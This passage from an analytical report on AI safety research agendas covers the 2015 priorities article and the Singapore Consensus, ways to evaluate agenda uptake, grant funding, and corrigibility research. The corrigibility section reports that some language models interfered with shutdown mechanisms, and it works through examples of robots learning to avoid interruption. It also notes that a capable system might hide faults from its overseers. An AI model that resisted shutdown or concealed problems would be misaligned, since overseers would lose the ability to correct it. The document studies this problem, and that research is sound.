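Some sources could have been coded differently. A 1984 article from *AI Magazine* is counted as economics because Russell and colleagues cite it on unemployment. A 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks is counted as computing because Song and colleagues use it as a source of research problems, but it could equally count as policy. Coding the 11 most doubtful cases to narrow the gap between the lists gives shares of 27 per cent for 2015 and 24 per cent for 2025. Coding eight others to widen it gives 35 and 15 per cent. The fall is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. Citation counts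 also favour fields that publish quickly, and machine-learning researchers release preprints far faster than lawyers or economists publish journal articles.

The disciplines in the 2015 article are also unevenly distributed. All 27 works from economics, law, policy, philosophy and ethics appear in its short-term half, 23 of them in the opening sections on the economy, law and ethics. The long-term half cites none, if a paper on game theory and three works on superintelligence by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers are counted as computing, as they are here. An economist would therefore find nothing to work on in the long-term half, although machines that outperform people at most tasks would surely affect the economy. The Singapore agenda resembles this long-term half in both its disciplines and its problems.

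### Who contributed in Singapore

The contributor lists for the two Singapore editions allow a count by sector, based on the first employer listed beside each name. The count groups public research bodies with universities, industry associations with companies, and intergovernmental organisations with governments. The 2026 figures exclude secretariat staff who had no part in the writing.

| Sector | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
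|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 46 (41%) | 36 (31%) |
| Non-profit organisations | 26 (23%) | 35 (30%) |
| Governments and intergovernmental bodies | 21 (19%) | 15 (13%) |
| Companies and industry associations | 20 (18%) | 21 (18%) |
| Not classified | 0 | 8 (7%) |
| Total | 113 | 115 |

The eight unclassified people have missing affiliations or ones too unclear to assign to a sector. Small changes in the table mean little, because people can change sector without changing what they do. Max Tegmark, for instance, is listed under MIT in 2025 and under the Future of Life Institute in 2026.

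Academics and non-profit staff outnumbered all other contributors in both 2025 and 2026. Six large developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) supplied 11 of the 113 contributors in 2025 and six in 2026. National safety institutes supplied nine in 2025 and at least four in 2026. The 2026 list also includes people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, whereas the 2025 list includes no one from a large Chinese technology company.

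A person's employer is weak evidence of their discipline. Many of the non-profits do technical work. Redwood Research, for example, develops methods for controlling AI systems that may be working against their overseers. Others study government, and the 2026 list includes people from the Brookings Institution, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. So people who knew about institutions took part, and the shortage of such knowledge in the text is due more to the rule on scope than to who was invited.

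Neither list shows an organisation that represents workers, consumers or patients. Bengio and colleagues rely on the Internet Watch Foundation and UNICEF for evidence on AI-generated sexual images of children, but neither appears among the contributors.

### Methods from nuclear power, aviation and medicine

Both Singapore editions make up for a narrow range of subjects by borrowing methods widely. The development section follows the order of traditional safety engineering (specify, validate, design, verify). System safety, the study of how a technical system can fail because of the people and organisation around it, also comes from safety engineering. Song and colleagues give the example of a company that notices worrying behaviour in its AI system. How much harm follows depends partly on whether employees have a way to tell senior managers, which no test of the model could reveal.

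Song and colleagues also list techniques for analysing accidents that have never happened, and note that nuclear safety, cybersecurity and flight control use them. In the Delphi method, experts make estimates separately, see a summary of the others' estimates, and revise their own. A bow-tie diagram puts a dangerous event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with the safeguards marked along the lines between them.

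An event tree turns such a diagram into numbers. Suppose a company expects 40 serious attempts a year to use its model for a cyberattack. A filter misses one attempt in ten, and monitoring misses one in five of those that get past the filter. The expected number of successes each year is

$$40 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.8.$$

The calculation doesn't assume that the two safeguards fail independently, because the second figure applies only to attempts that have already beaten the filter. But it does need trustworthy figures. Operators of nuclear plants have decades of records on how often a pump fails, and they don't have to account for pumps finding new ways to fail, as attackers find new ways past a filter. If someone publishes a trick that gets half of all attempts past the filter, the expected number of successes jumps from 0.8 to 4. Song and colleagues note that these techniques are not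 yet widely used for AI, and the lack of stable failure rates is probably one reason.

The idea of a safety margin comes from measurement science. Suppose a company decides that a score of 50 on a test of dangerous ability is too high. If the test can be off by 15 points, the company has to act at 35 to be safe. If the test can be off by only 5 points, the company could wait until 45. Song and colleagues argue that more precise measurement would reduce the need for large margins, which gives developers a commercial reason to support this research.

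The calculation assumes that a test result is as likely to be too high as too low. Bengio and colleagues explain that this is often false for AI, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. A margin that allows for random error will not cover an error that is nearly always in the same direction.

Medicine supplies the trial. In an "uplift study", some participants attempt a task with an AI system's help and others attempt it without. Suppose 200 novices work in each group, and 30 succeed with the system (15 per cent) against 20 without it (10 per cent). The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance between repeated trials, is

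$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200}} \approx 0.033.$$

The difference of 5 percentage points is about one and a half standard errors, so chance could explain it. With 800 people in each group, the same success rates would be three standard errors apart, which would be fairly convincing evidence. Trials that can detect a modest but dangerous effect are therefore large and expensive.

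Trials are also slow. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2026 study of how much language models helped novices with biology. It tested models from mid-2025, and developers had released newer ones by the time it came out. Unlike a drug, an AI product often changes during testing. Song and colleagues also borrow the practice of starting with small, controlled trials and expanding gradually, which may transfer better because a company can do it with each new release.

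### Ashby's law and the limits of oversight

The oldest borrowed idea is Ashby's law, from W. Ross Ashby's 1956 introduction to cybernetics. A simple version of the law implies that a controller should generally need to be as complex as the thing it controls.

Let $D$ be the number of different disturbances a controller may face and $R$ the number of responses it has. Assume that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then turn at most one disturbance into a given outcome, so $R$ responses can bring at most $R$ disturbances to that outcome. The number of different outcomes must therefore satisfy

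$$\text{number of outcomes} \geq \frac{D}{R}.$$

An overseer with three responses to 12 kinds of misbehaviour will end up with at least four different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the overseer needs 12 responses.

The assumption matters because one response can sometimes deal with every disturbance. Cutting the power stops a machine whatever it was doing, which is why a person can control equipment far more complicated than a switch. Ashby's law therefore doesn't prove that people cannot control a system cleverer than they are. It applies more strongly when they want the system to keep doing useful work while they correct it, since they then can't just shut it down. People also have to notice that something is wrong before they press the switch, and a capable system might hide it.

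Song and colleagues apply Ashby's law to human overseers, whose limits include thinking speed, expertise and attention to detail. They add that researchers still have to work out how to express these measures. Until then, a company can use the law as a warning but not to calculate how many overseers it needs. The 2026 bibliography no longer includes Ashby's book.

### Voting over how an AI system should behave

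Both editions draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, to address disagreements about how an AI system should behave. For example, three users might have to settle whether a chatbot should respond to a contested political question by refusing, presenting several views, or giving one answer.

| User | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
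| Ana | Refuse | Several views | One answer |
| Ben | Several views | One answer | Refuse |
| Chen | One answer | Refuse | Several views |

Two of the three users would rather the chatbot refuse than present several views, two would rather it present several views than give one answer, and two would rather it give one answer than refuse. Majority voting can't settle the choice, because whichever option the developer picks, two of the three users prefer the same alternative. Song and colleagues call such disagreement "fundamentally unsolvable" and recommend procedures that people accept as fair even when they lose.

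A voting rule still needs a list of voters. If the developer surveys only paying customers in English, the procedure may be perfectly fair to them but ignore everyone else the chatbot affects. Mathematics can't settle who belongs on the list, because that is a question about power and institutions.

### The case for a technical scope

Neither Singapore edition explains why it excludes policy research. The most plausible defence is that the exclusion makes international cooperation easier. Governments disagree about how to regulate AI and who should lead in it, but scientists in China and the United States can both want a test that detects dangerous abilities. An agenda limited to such problems can list people from Tsinghua University and MIT, or from Huawei and Microsoft, without requiring them to take sides on a law.

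The drafters don't claim that the agenda covers everything. Song and colleagues described technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient, and Bengio and colleagues write more bluntly that they "will be far from sufficient" without robust policies. On this view, the agenda is one part of a division of labour and shouldn't be faulted for leaving subjects such as labour law to others.

The diplomatic argument is reasonable, but it requires a clearer line between technical and political research than exists. Both editions call for research on computer chips that can report what is running on them. One of the main works they cite for this is a RAND paper on technical ways to exempt certain chips from export controls. Chinese and American contributors can agree that the engineering is interesting, but how the chips are used is one of the most contested questions between their governments.

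The 2026 companion report on AI agents also suggests that agreement is possible beyond technical research. Contributors from rival countries accepted a document that sets out principles for how organisations should behave and compares rules from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. They might not accept one on export controls or military AI, but that is a reason to leave out those topics rather than a whole discipline.

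### The case against it

Critics of a purely technical approach argue that it leaves out knowledge of how institutions work and what affected people know about their own situation. The 2026 revision acknowledges part of this criticism. In its passage on reconciling different people's values, Bengio and colleagues warn against "pluralism washing", in which technical methods for representing many viewpoints distract from systematic bias and from who holds power over AI. The critics they cite there include Pratyusha Kalluri, who urged readers of *Nature* in 2020 to look at how AI shifts power and not only at whether it is fair, and Mona Sloane, who argued with her co-authors in 2022 that participation is not a "design fix" for machine learning.

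The strongest evidence for the critics comes from Bengio and colleagues' account of recent accidents. They write that researchers had for years predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and known how to prevent them, but that market incentives alone were not enough to avoid them. Elsewhere they write that prompting, further training, adversarial testing and monitoring would probably have worked. Improving these methods would not have helped a company that wasn't using the existing versions.

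Bengio and colleagues therefore make it a research priority to understand the processes inside companies that lead to missing or inadequate safeguards, and how to design better incentives. This is work for people who study organisations, using interviews, internal documents and comparisons between firms. The priority appears at the start of the development section, among problems about training data and resistance to attack, though the agenda says policy research is out of scope. An agenda that included the study of institutions could have treated it in more detail and said who should do the work.

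Emotional dependence on chatbots most clearly shows the value of what affected people know. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2026 study of a ChatGPT discussion forum, where talk of attachment and dependence rose sharply nearly six months before journalists reported the problem. Users were describing the harm in public while official tests were measuring something else. Analyzing their posts is a technical method, since a program can do the counting, but it works only because somebody decided to treat users' own accounts as evidence.

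A broader scope would not necessarily have improved the Singapore Consensus, because a list that covers every discipline can easily be too thin to guide any of them. The 2015 article had a broader scope, and many of its entries on law and economics are a few questions long, with no method for answering them. The people most affected by automation had no visible part in the article, although Russell and colleagues did ask how lawyers, ethicists and policymakers should engage the public.

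### Whether the new section on resilience answers the critics

The fourth area of the 2026 edition, on preparing society for failures, is the closest the Singapore agenda comes to the critics' subject because it deals directly with institutions. Bengio and colleagues want research on how companies and governments should report incidents, how institutions recover from disruption, and rules for markets that include AI agents. They describe resilience as inherently interdisciplinary and cite work on law and on the gradual loss of human influence over institutions.

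The section only partly answers the question of institutions. Its proposals for agents come mainly from mechanism design and include reputation systems, contracts, mediation and identity checks that would make self-interested programs cooperate. These could be useful, but they concern institutions that nobody has built yet. The failures that Bengio and colleagues describe happened in existing companies under existing incentives, and the section has much less on how to change those. They also concede that institutions may not adapt quickly enough to use the new designs.

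The section offers little on affected people. The public appears mostly as something to protect, educate or monitor. Under its proposals, companies would identify psychologically vulnerable users from their conversations, and people would learn to recognise AI propaganda and scams. Both are sensible, but neither gives users a say in which harms researchers study. Addressing the critics' point about participation would require a different kind of entry, such as research on how patients, workers or parents could help choose what a test measures, or on whether their involvement changes the results.

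Bengio and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem in their conclusion. They note that contributors from only some parts of the world drafted the agenda, in English, and that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. In their section on assessing AI's effects, they write that research must take under-represented people into account but propose no method for doing so, although they describe bug bounties and uplift studies there in some detail.

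## How to tell whether research followed an agenda

Uptake is the extent to which researchers later work on an agenda's problems because the agenda named them. Counting papers on those problems is fairly easy, but the count includes papers that people would have written without the agenda.

### Why a match proves little

Agendas often record what their writers already planned to do. Several contributors to each AI agenda were already working on problems it lists. They would probably have continued without the meetings, and their later papers would still match the agendas.

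A broad list also matches almost anything. Suppose a list has 20 entries and each covers a random tenth of the papers in a field. The share of papers that match at least one entry is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88,$$

even if no researcher has ever read the list.

Something similar happened with childhood cancer research in Britain. The James Lind Alliance, a non-profit organisation, helps patients, carers and clinicians agree on research priorities. One of its partnerships listed 23 questions about childhood cancer. Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance...*, compared those questions with 452 grants from 30 funders. Every grant matched at least one question, and 365 matched the same very broad one, about finding more effective and kinder treatments. But five questions had no grants, including how to make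 being in hospital a better experience, which children had ranked first.

The grant counts also don't measure the list's effect on research. Bish and colleagues counted grants from January 2020 onwards, but the partnership only began collecting questions that year, so the earliest grants can't have been responses to the finished list. Their method was meant to find neglected questions, and it does that well.

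### How a list can change research

Grant calls are the most direct way for an agenda to influence research. For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 people with knowledge of 25 partnerships. Some funders had invited proposals on a listed priority, and others had used the list as one criterion in open competitions. None of the charities interviewed had decided to fund only listed priorities.

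One funder consulted nobody from the partnership and worded its call for proposals so badly that no one could answer it. Other calls attracted few good applications, which led some interviewees to conclude that the field lacked people with the skills or the interest. When a field lacks such people, recruitment has to come first. One charity organised an international workshop on a priority that few researchers could study. A new institute can recruit on a larger scale by employing people to work on a neglected problem for years.

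Official mandates create demand for research. For example, a law that requires companies to test AI systems for dangerous abilities gives them a reason to pay for better tests. In health, Staley and colleagues report that a Canadian partnership on dementia influenced the government's national strategy, which then emphasised stigma and early treatment.

Researchers can also come across a priority list in a paper or a talk and cite it, but this seems to have less effect on what they study. The researchers Staley and colleagues heard about mostly used a list to strengthen the case for a study they already planned. No interviewee described a researcher who changed plans to take up a listed priority or dropped a topic because it wasn't on the list. Such changes may still happen, since only three people were interviewed as researchers who had used a list.

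Having an organisation to promote an agenda also matters. One interviewee had led partnerships on both eczema and cellulitis, a skin infection. Eczema had a patient society to promote its list afterwards, but cellulitis had no organisation of its own and lost momentum.

### Four tests

The simplest test is topic match, which counts the later papers or grants on each listed problem. It can show that nobody worked on a problem, but not why people worked on the others. The result also depends heavily on the counting rules. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* (Jun, Manns and colleagues, 2015) compared research on kidney dialysis from 2010 to 2013 with a Canadian top 10 list of priorities, and excluded studies that were merely related to a listed topic. For example, research on heart disease and mental functioning in dialysis patients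 did not count towards the priority on heart health. Only 194 of 1,116 published studies (17 per cent) matched, whereas all of the childhood cancer grants did.

A citation is somewhat stronger evidence because it shows that the writers knew about the list. But they may have added the reference after choosing their topic, as Staley and colleagues' interviews suggest. Research that doesn't cite the list may still have been influenced by it, because a doctoral student may choose a subject from a funder's call without knowing that the funder took it from the list.

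Funding records are better evidence that research followed an agenda. The evaluator looks for a call for proposals that names the priority list, a grant awarded under that call, and papers that acknowledge the grant. Staley and colleagues describe a case where the first two steps are clear. A British public funder responded to a priority on continence problems in disabled children by requesting a survey of health service practice. Parents pointed out that this would miss what families do for themselves, so they added that to the successful application, and two of them became co-investigators.

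Even when funding can be traced to an agenda, the amount can overstate the agenda's effect. If a foundation gives a laboratory £1 million for a listed problem, and the laboratory moves £600,000 of its own money from that problem to another, spending on the problem rises by only £400,000. Researchers may also relabel a project they wanted to do anyway so that it fits the agenda, a kind of "gaming" that worried some of Staley and colleagues' interviewees.

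The strongest of the four tests compares listed problems with similar unlisted problems. It is the only test that estimates what would have happened without the list.

### A worked example

Suppose an agenda names a topic on which researchers publish 50 papers a year. Ten years later they publish 400. That looks like a success, but the whole field has meanwhile grown from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000. The topic's share has changed from

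$$\frac{50}{1{,}000} = 5\% \qquad \text{to} \qquad \frac{400}{10{,}000} = 4\%.$$

If the topic had kept its share, there would be 500 papers, so it has grown more slowly than its field.

This doesn't prove that the agenda failed, since the share might have fallen further without it. Suppose similar topics that the agenda left out also started at 5 per cent and fell to 3 per cent. The estimated effect of the agenda is then the listed topic's change minus the change in the others:

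$$(4 - 5) - (3 - 5) = +1 \text{ percentage point},$$

or about 100 extra papers a year. If the unlisted topics had instead risen to 6 per cent, the same calculation would give −2 points, or 200 papers fewer. Nothing about the listed topic differs between the two cases, so the verdict depends entirely on the comparison.

The choice of comparison topics is therefore the test's weak point. People who write agendas try to pick problems that are about to matter, and research on those problems would tend to grow faster anyway. An evaluator can partly check for this by looking at the years before the agenda. If research on the listed topic was already growing faster than research on the comparison topics, the agenda probably deserves less credit.

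Comparing shares also can't detect an agenda's effect when it helps the whole field. If a list and the publicity around it persuade many people to enter a field, listed and unlisted topics may grow at the same rate, leaving their shares unchanged.

### What other fields have found

In 2008, conservation scientists and practitioners used discussion and voting to choose 100 questions whose answers would do most for the world's biodiversity. For *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* (2018), Jucker, Wintle and colleagues asked 222 people in the field to score the relevance of ten randomly chosen questions each. They estimated research effort by counting review papers since 2009 that dealt with each question, and judged 2,142 of the 6,934 papers they assessed to be pertinent.

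The correlation between relevance and effort was 0.29, so relevance accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in effort. Jucker and colleagues identified 21 "knowledge gaps", questions with above-average relevance and below-average effort. Many were about rivers and lakes, how society shapes people's relationship with nature, or whether conservation measures work. If relevance and effort were unrelated, about 25 of the 100 questions would fall into this category by chance, so the number of gaps means less than it seems to.

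Even the weak correlation has two possible explanations. Researchers may work hardest on the most important questions, or people may consider a question important because they have read a lot about it. Respondents did give higher scores to questions they knew well, but Jucker and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. They didn't count papers from before the list or on questions outside it, so they couldn't measure how much the list changed research. They found that 229 publications had cited the original list by July 2016, 70 of them to justify research on its topics.

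The palliative care partnership is unusual among health priority-setting projects because evaluators checked twice whether research matched its questions. Marie Curie's *grant mapping analysis 2017* (2017) compared research from 2014 with 83 questions from patients, carers and professionals. Crooks and Best (2023), in *Addressing the palliative and end of life care research priorities*, then mapped grants that started between January 2015 and October 2022 against the top 11. According to Bish and colleagues, some money had gone to the top priorities by then, but the first of them, care outside working hours, ranked only ninth in direct funding. A before-and-after comparison is better than a single count, but the two studies cover different lengths of time and different numbers of questions, and neither shows what happened to similar questions that the partnership left out.

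A much more favourable result comes from emergency medicine for children. In 2015, a research network in the UK and Ireland published priorities based on questions from its members. According to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, studies across several hospitals have since addressed most of these priorities. The list may well have helped, because the network existed to run such studies and built its research agenda on the list. But according to the article, the professionals involved may also have had their own research agendas, which would have produced some of the same studies.

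### Scoring problems instead of collecting them

The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) developed a method for ranking research questions. Experts propose the questions, and then many of them judge each one by answering yes or no on criteria such as whether the research could be done and whether it would reduce inequality. The standard version has five criteria. If 50 experts score a proposal, and 45 say yes on one criterion, 35 on another and 40 on each of the other three, the scores are 90, 70, 80, 80 and 80 per cent, and the average is 80 per cent. Organisers can also give some criteria more weight.

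*Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, a history by one of the method's developers, counts more than 200 published exercises. It also describes simulations in which adding scorers beyond about 45 to 55 knowledgeable people did not significantly change the ranking. The Singapore meetings each had more than 100 participants, but they came from many specialities and might not all have been able to judge every problem. Even a stable ranking can be wrong, because it only measures what a group of experts expects.

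The World Health Organization used the method for its newborn health priorities, which Yoshida, Rudan and colleagues (2014) published in *Newborn health research priorities beyond 2015*. The organisers approached 600 experts, of whom 132 proposed questions and 91 scored the resulting list of 205, according to *Setting research priorities to improve global newborn health and prevent stillbirths by 2025*. For *Global newborn health research priorities identified in 2014*, Gupta, Rao and colleagues (2022) searched publications, trial registries and funders' websites for work on 20 priorities. They rated uptake as high for eight, moderate for 11 and absent for one, on training community health workers to treat newborn sepsis at home.

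Gupta and colleagues use "uptake" to mean that suitable research took place, whether or not the list prompted it. Their search began in July 2014, so it probably picked up some studies that researchers had planned before the list came out. Two of the four evaluators, Sachiyo Yoshida and Rajiv Bahl, had also worked on the list.

The scores would allow a much better test. Gupta and colleagues searched only for the 20 priorities, but the experts had also scored 185 other questions, some of which probably came close to making the list. If research on the priorities grew faster than research on those close questions, the list would be a likely explanation, because experts had rated the two groups almost equally. James Lind partnerships allow a similar comparison, since they cut a shortlist of 20 to 30 questions to a top 10 and publish both.

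Neither AI agenda has scores or a published list of rejected proposals. The only ranking in either is the 2026 Singapore edition's choice of three "critical" priorities. An evaluator therefore has to find comparison topics elsewhere.

### Which tests the AI agendas allow

| Test | 2015 article | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Topic match | More than ten years of papers to count | About 17 months since the first edition and three since the second |
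| Citation | Possible, if the evaluator separates the article from the open letter of the same name | Possible, but early |
| Traced money | The Future of Life Institute wrote its longer survey partly for "potential grantees", so there should be grants to trace | Counts only if a funder names the agenda as a reason |
| Comparison | Problems that the article left out, such as interpretability and discrimination | Problems that the 2026 edition dropped, once enough time has passed |

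The order of events matters most when looking at funding for research on the Singapore agenda. The UK's AI Security Institute had already published the research areas it wanted to fund, and Song and colleagues used them as a source. A British grant in one of those areas would therefore match the Singapore Consensus even if the document had no influence on it.

Interpretability is an imperfect comparison for the 2015 article because the Future of Life Institute's survey suggested such work to potential grantees, so some of the same money may have gone to it. Research on discrimination by AI systems was less exposed to the article's influence, but discrimination is less like the problems on the list than interpretability is, and news coverage of biased systems may have driven research on it.

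The topics that the Singapore drafters removed in 2026, including corrigibility and deliberately flawed test models, may eventually offer a cleaner comparison. All of them met the rules for inclusion in 2025. If research on them slows relative to research on the topics that stayed, the agenda may be part of the cause, unless the drafters removed them because they expected interest to fade.

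## What happened to the 2015 priorities

The article's most direct effect was a grant programme. Soon after the Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. According to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Musk said that leading AI researchers were calling safety important and that he agreed. The institute issued a call for proposals the same month, offering about $6 million in a first round. It attached the priorities document that later became the article, and the call's list of suitable topics repeats most of the article's headings.

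Nearly 300 teams applied, requesting a total of $105 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). Tegmark's *And the winners are…* (2015) announced 37 awards on 1 July 2015. The institute puts the total awarded at $7.1 million in the annual report and $6.5 million on the page for its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, but the individual awards listed add up to $6.7 million. About one in eight applicants received money, and the programme funded roughly 6 per cent of the sum requested.

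Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000 to Musk's funding after its staff read applications and concluded that good ones would otherwise go unfunded.

### Which headings got the money

The table sorts the awards by the article's headings, which the institute did not do. The sorting is based on each project's title and summary, and some of the choices are debatable. For example, MIRI won an award that covers corrigibility, which belongs under control, but most of the award's topics belong under validity.

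| Heading | Awards | Amount | Typical projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 14 | $2.62 million | Learning human values; moral rules for planning; coping with unfamiliar conditions |
| Policy | 1 | $1.50 million | A joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre |
| Verification | 5 | $0.78 million | Proofs about robots and about software that reasons with probabilities |
| Law and ethics | 3 | $0.38 million | Liability; autonomous weapons; a code of ethics for researchers |
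| Meetings and training | 3 | $0.38 million | Workshops; a summer school for gifted pupils |
| Economics | 3 | $0.35 million | Tax policy; trading programs; a summit on work |
| Control | 3 | $0.30 million | Human oversight; robots that explain themselves |
| Forecasting advanced AI | 4 | $0.29 million | Paths to superintelligence; comparing brains with computers |
| Security | 1 | $0.10 million | Attacks on learning systems |

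The institute had expected to give about half of the money to computer science, a fifth to policy, 15 per cent to law, ethics and economics, and 15 per cent to education. It gave 57 per cent to computer science, 22 per cent to policy, 11 per cent to law, ethics and economics, and 6 per cent to education. The rest went to forecasting.

Several of the article's problems received little or no funding. No research award went to labour-market forecasting. Michael Webb of Stanford University received $76,318 to work out tax policy for an increasingly automated economy, and $69,000 went to a one-day summit in Washington on the future of work. No project set out to study containers for AI systems or the conditions under which a system would acquire resources. Rejected proposals are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers turned down work on these problems or nobody applied to do it.

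Many winners had ties to the article. Russell received the largest project grant, $342,727, and five more awards went to people whom he, Dewey and Tegmark thank for their comments. Those six awards make up 18 per cent of the money. At least ten winners had written work that the article cites. Open Philanthropy, which had access to the proposals and the panel's written reports, thought the panel had judged consistently on quality. Even so, the close fit between the list and the awards is weak evidence of the list's influence, because some of the same people were involved in both.

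### What the programme produced

The main evaluation is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). It repeats the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers, along with 87 workshops that the winners organised or attended. The institute's page lists 43 publications, but some are working papers and one is a technical report from 2013, two years before the awards.

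Open Philanthropy's staff thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising and would probably not have happened without the programme. But eight awards went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and these recipients might well have done similar work anyway. The staff had also become more worried about researchers describing a project as safety work while continuing what they were already doing.

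The evaluators were not independent. Daniel Dewey, one of the two staff members whose impressions the update reports, had co-written the article and helped run the competition, and the institute's staff reviewed the text before publication. The favourable judgements are therefore less convincing, but the admission about work that would have happened anyway is more convincing because it counts against their own programme.

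The awards also helped build research centres. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for the Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. At Berkeley, Russell and two colleagues taught a graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI" in spring 2016, and later that year Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy gave the new centre about $5.6 million, more than all 32 project grants of 2015 combined.

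### Corrigibility

The clearest link between the article and later research is in work on corrigibility. MIRI received $250,000, partly to develop better toy models of a system that accepts correction, and the grant's abstract cites the priorities document. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which the Future of Life Institute lists among the programme's results.

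Newspapers described that paper as Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that this is misleading, because installing an off-switch is easy and the hard part is training a system that doesn't learn to avoid being switched off.

Suppose a warehouse robot can take a corridor, where finishing the job earns 10 points, or a detour, where it earns 6. People stop it in the corridor half the time, and then it earns nothing. A robot that learns from its average result values the corridor at 5 and switches to the detour, so it has learned to avoid the people who stop it. Some learning methods instead estimate what an action would be worth if the robot always acted as well as possible afterwards. A robot using one of these methods still values the corridor at 10 and keeps taking it despite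 the interruptions.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a similar corridor with an off-switch and a button that disables it. However, according to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), the remedy works only if the description of the world leaves out the robot itself and the shutdown signal. A more capable system would know about both.

Russell's group at Berkeley tried a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Its robot is unsure whether its plan is what the person wants. Suppose it thinks that there is a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. If she always knows which is true and switches the robot off when the plan is bad, then

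$$\text{value of acting at once} = 0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2,$$

$$\text{value of letting her decide} = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6.$$

The robot gains by leaving the switch alone. But if the person decides wrongly with probability $e$, the value of letting her decide falls to $6 - 10e$, which is less than 2 once she is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. A robot that is certain about its plan gains nothing from her judgement. The approach therefore depends on the person being competent and the robot staying uncertain, which it may not do if it learns a lot about people.

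Theorists were still working on the shutdown problem in 2025. The usual criteria come from a paper by Nate Soares and others, which the 2015 article cites. There are five: the system must shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, must not prevent the pressing, must not cause it, must build the same shutdown behaviour into any new systems it creates, and must otherwise pursue its task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward signal can guarantee all five for a system that maximises its total reward over time. It proposes giving the system several separate scores, ranked by priority, so that it compares options on safety first and considers the task only to choose among equally safe options.

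In another 2025 proposal, by Elliott Thornley, the system compares only futures of the same length, so it gains nothing by giving something up to stay switched on. *Corrigibility Transformation* argues that this can reduce performance and still falls short of corrigibility.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported that some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Russell and colleagues had predicted this kind of behaviour from an argument about goals. The proposed remedies, however, have mostly been studied in proofs and toy environments, and a company can't simply apply them to a chatbot whose reward nobody has written down.

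Researchers clearly followed up on this problem, but the article may not have been the reason. Soares and his colleagues at MIRI had already posed it and would very probably have kept working on it without the article. The grants paid for some of the work, and the article presented the problem to readers of *AI Magazine*.

### Reasoning under logical uncertainty

MIRI's work on logical uncertainty produced the most impressive theoretical result on the institute's list, *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and others. The paper gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical facts that have not yet been calculated, such as a distant digit of $\pi$.

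Garrabrant and his colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. If the market prices each of the ten possible values of a digit at 30 cents, a trader can sell one share in each for a total of $3, pay out only $1 when someone calculates the digit, and keep $2. She can then do the same with the next digit. The researchers require that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They proved that an algorithm can meet this condition and that its prices then have many of the properties one would want from probabilities.

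The algorithm also comes to trust its own future beliefs, which is relevant to the obstacle from Löb's theorem. But it is far too slow to run on any real problem, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run.

Two smaller awards funded work on the problem of machines that modify themselves. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge received $36,750 to build toy versions of existing partial solutions. The Swiss laboratory IDSIA received $196,650 for an approach that avoids Löb's theorem by abandoning proof. Systems built this way make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep those that work.

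Researchers did the work the article asked for, with money it had helped to attract, but most of them later stopped. MIRI announced in 2024 that it would focus on policy and public communication, and the Singapore Consensus left this work out. The work had always depended on a very small group of specialists, and no company had a use for the results.

### Learning values from behaviour

Russell's grant is the best example of funding traceable from the article to a result. His abstract promised a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning", which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues published the following year as *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The paper answers two objections to the older method. A robot that copies the goals it observes might start wanting coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. The older method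 also assumes that the person simply does the task well, and such a person may be a poor teacher.

They define a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. One of their examples involves office supplies. Let $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, stand for how much the person prefers paperclips to staples, so that

$$\text{reward} = \theta \times \text{paperclips} + (1 - \theta) \times \text{staples}.$$

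The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose each paperclip is worth $\theta = 0.52$ to her, a very slight preference for paperclips. If only her own two items counted, her best choice would be two paperclips, worth 1.04. From this choice the robot learns only that $\theta$ is above 0.5. If it considers every value from 0.5 to 1 equally likely, its average guess is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth only 46.8 to her.

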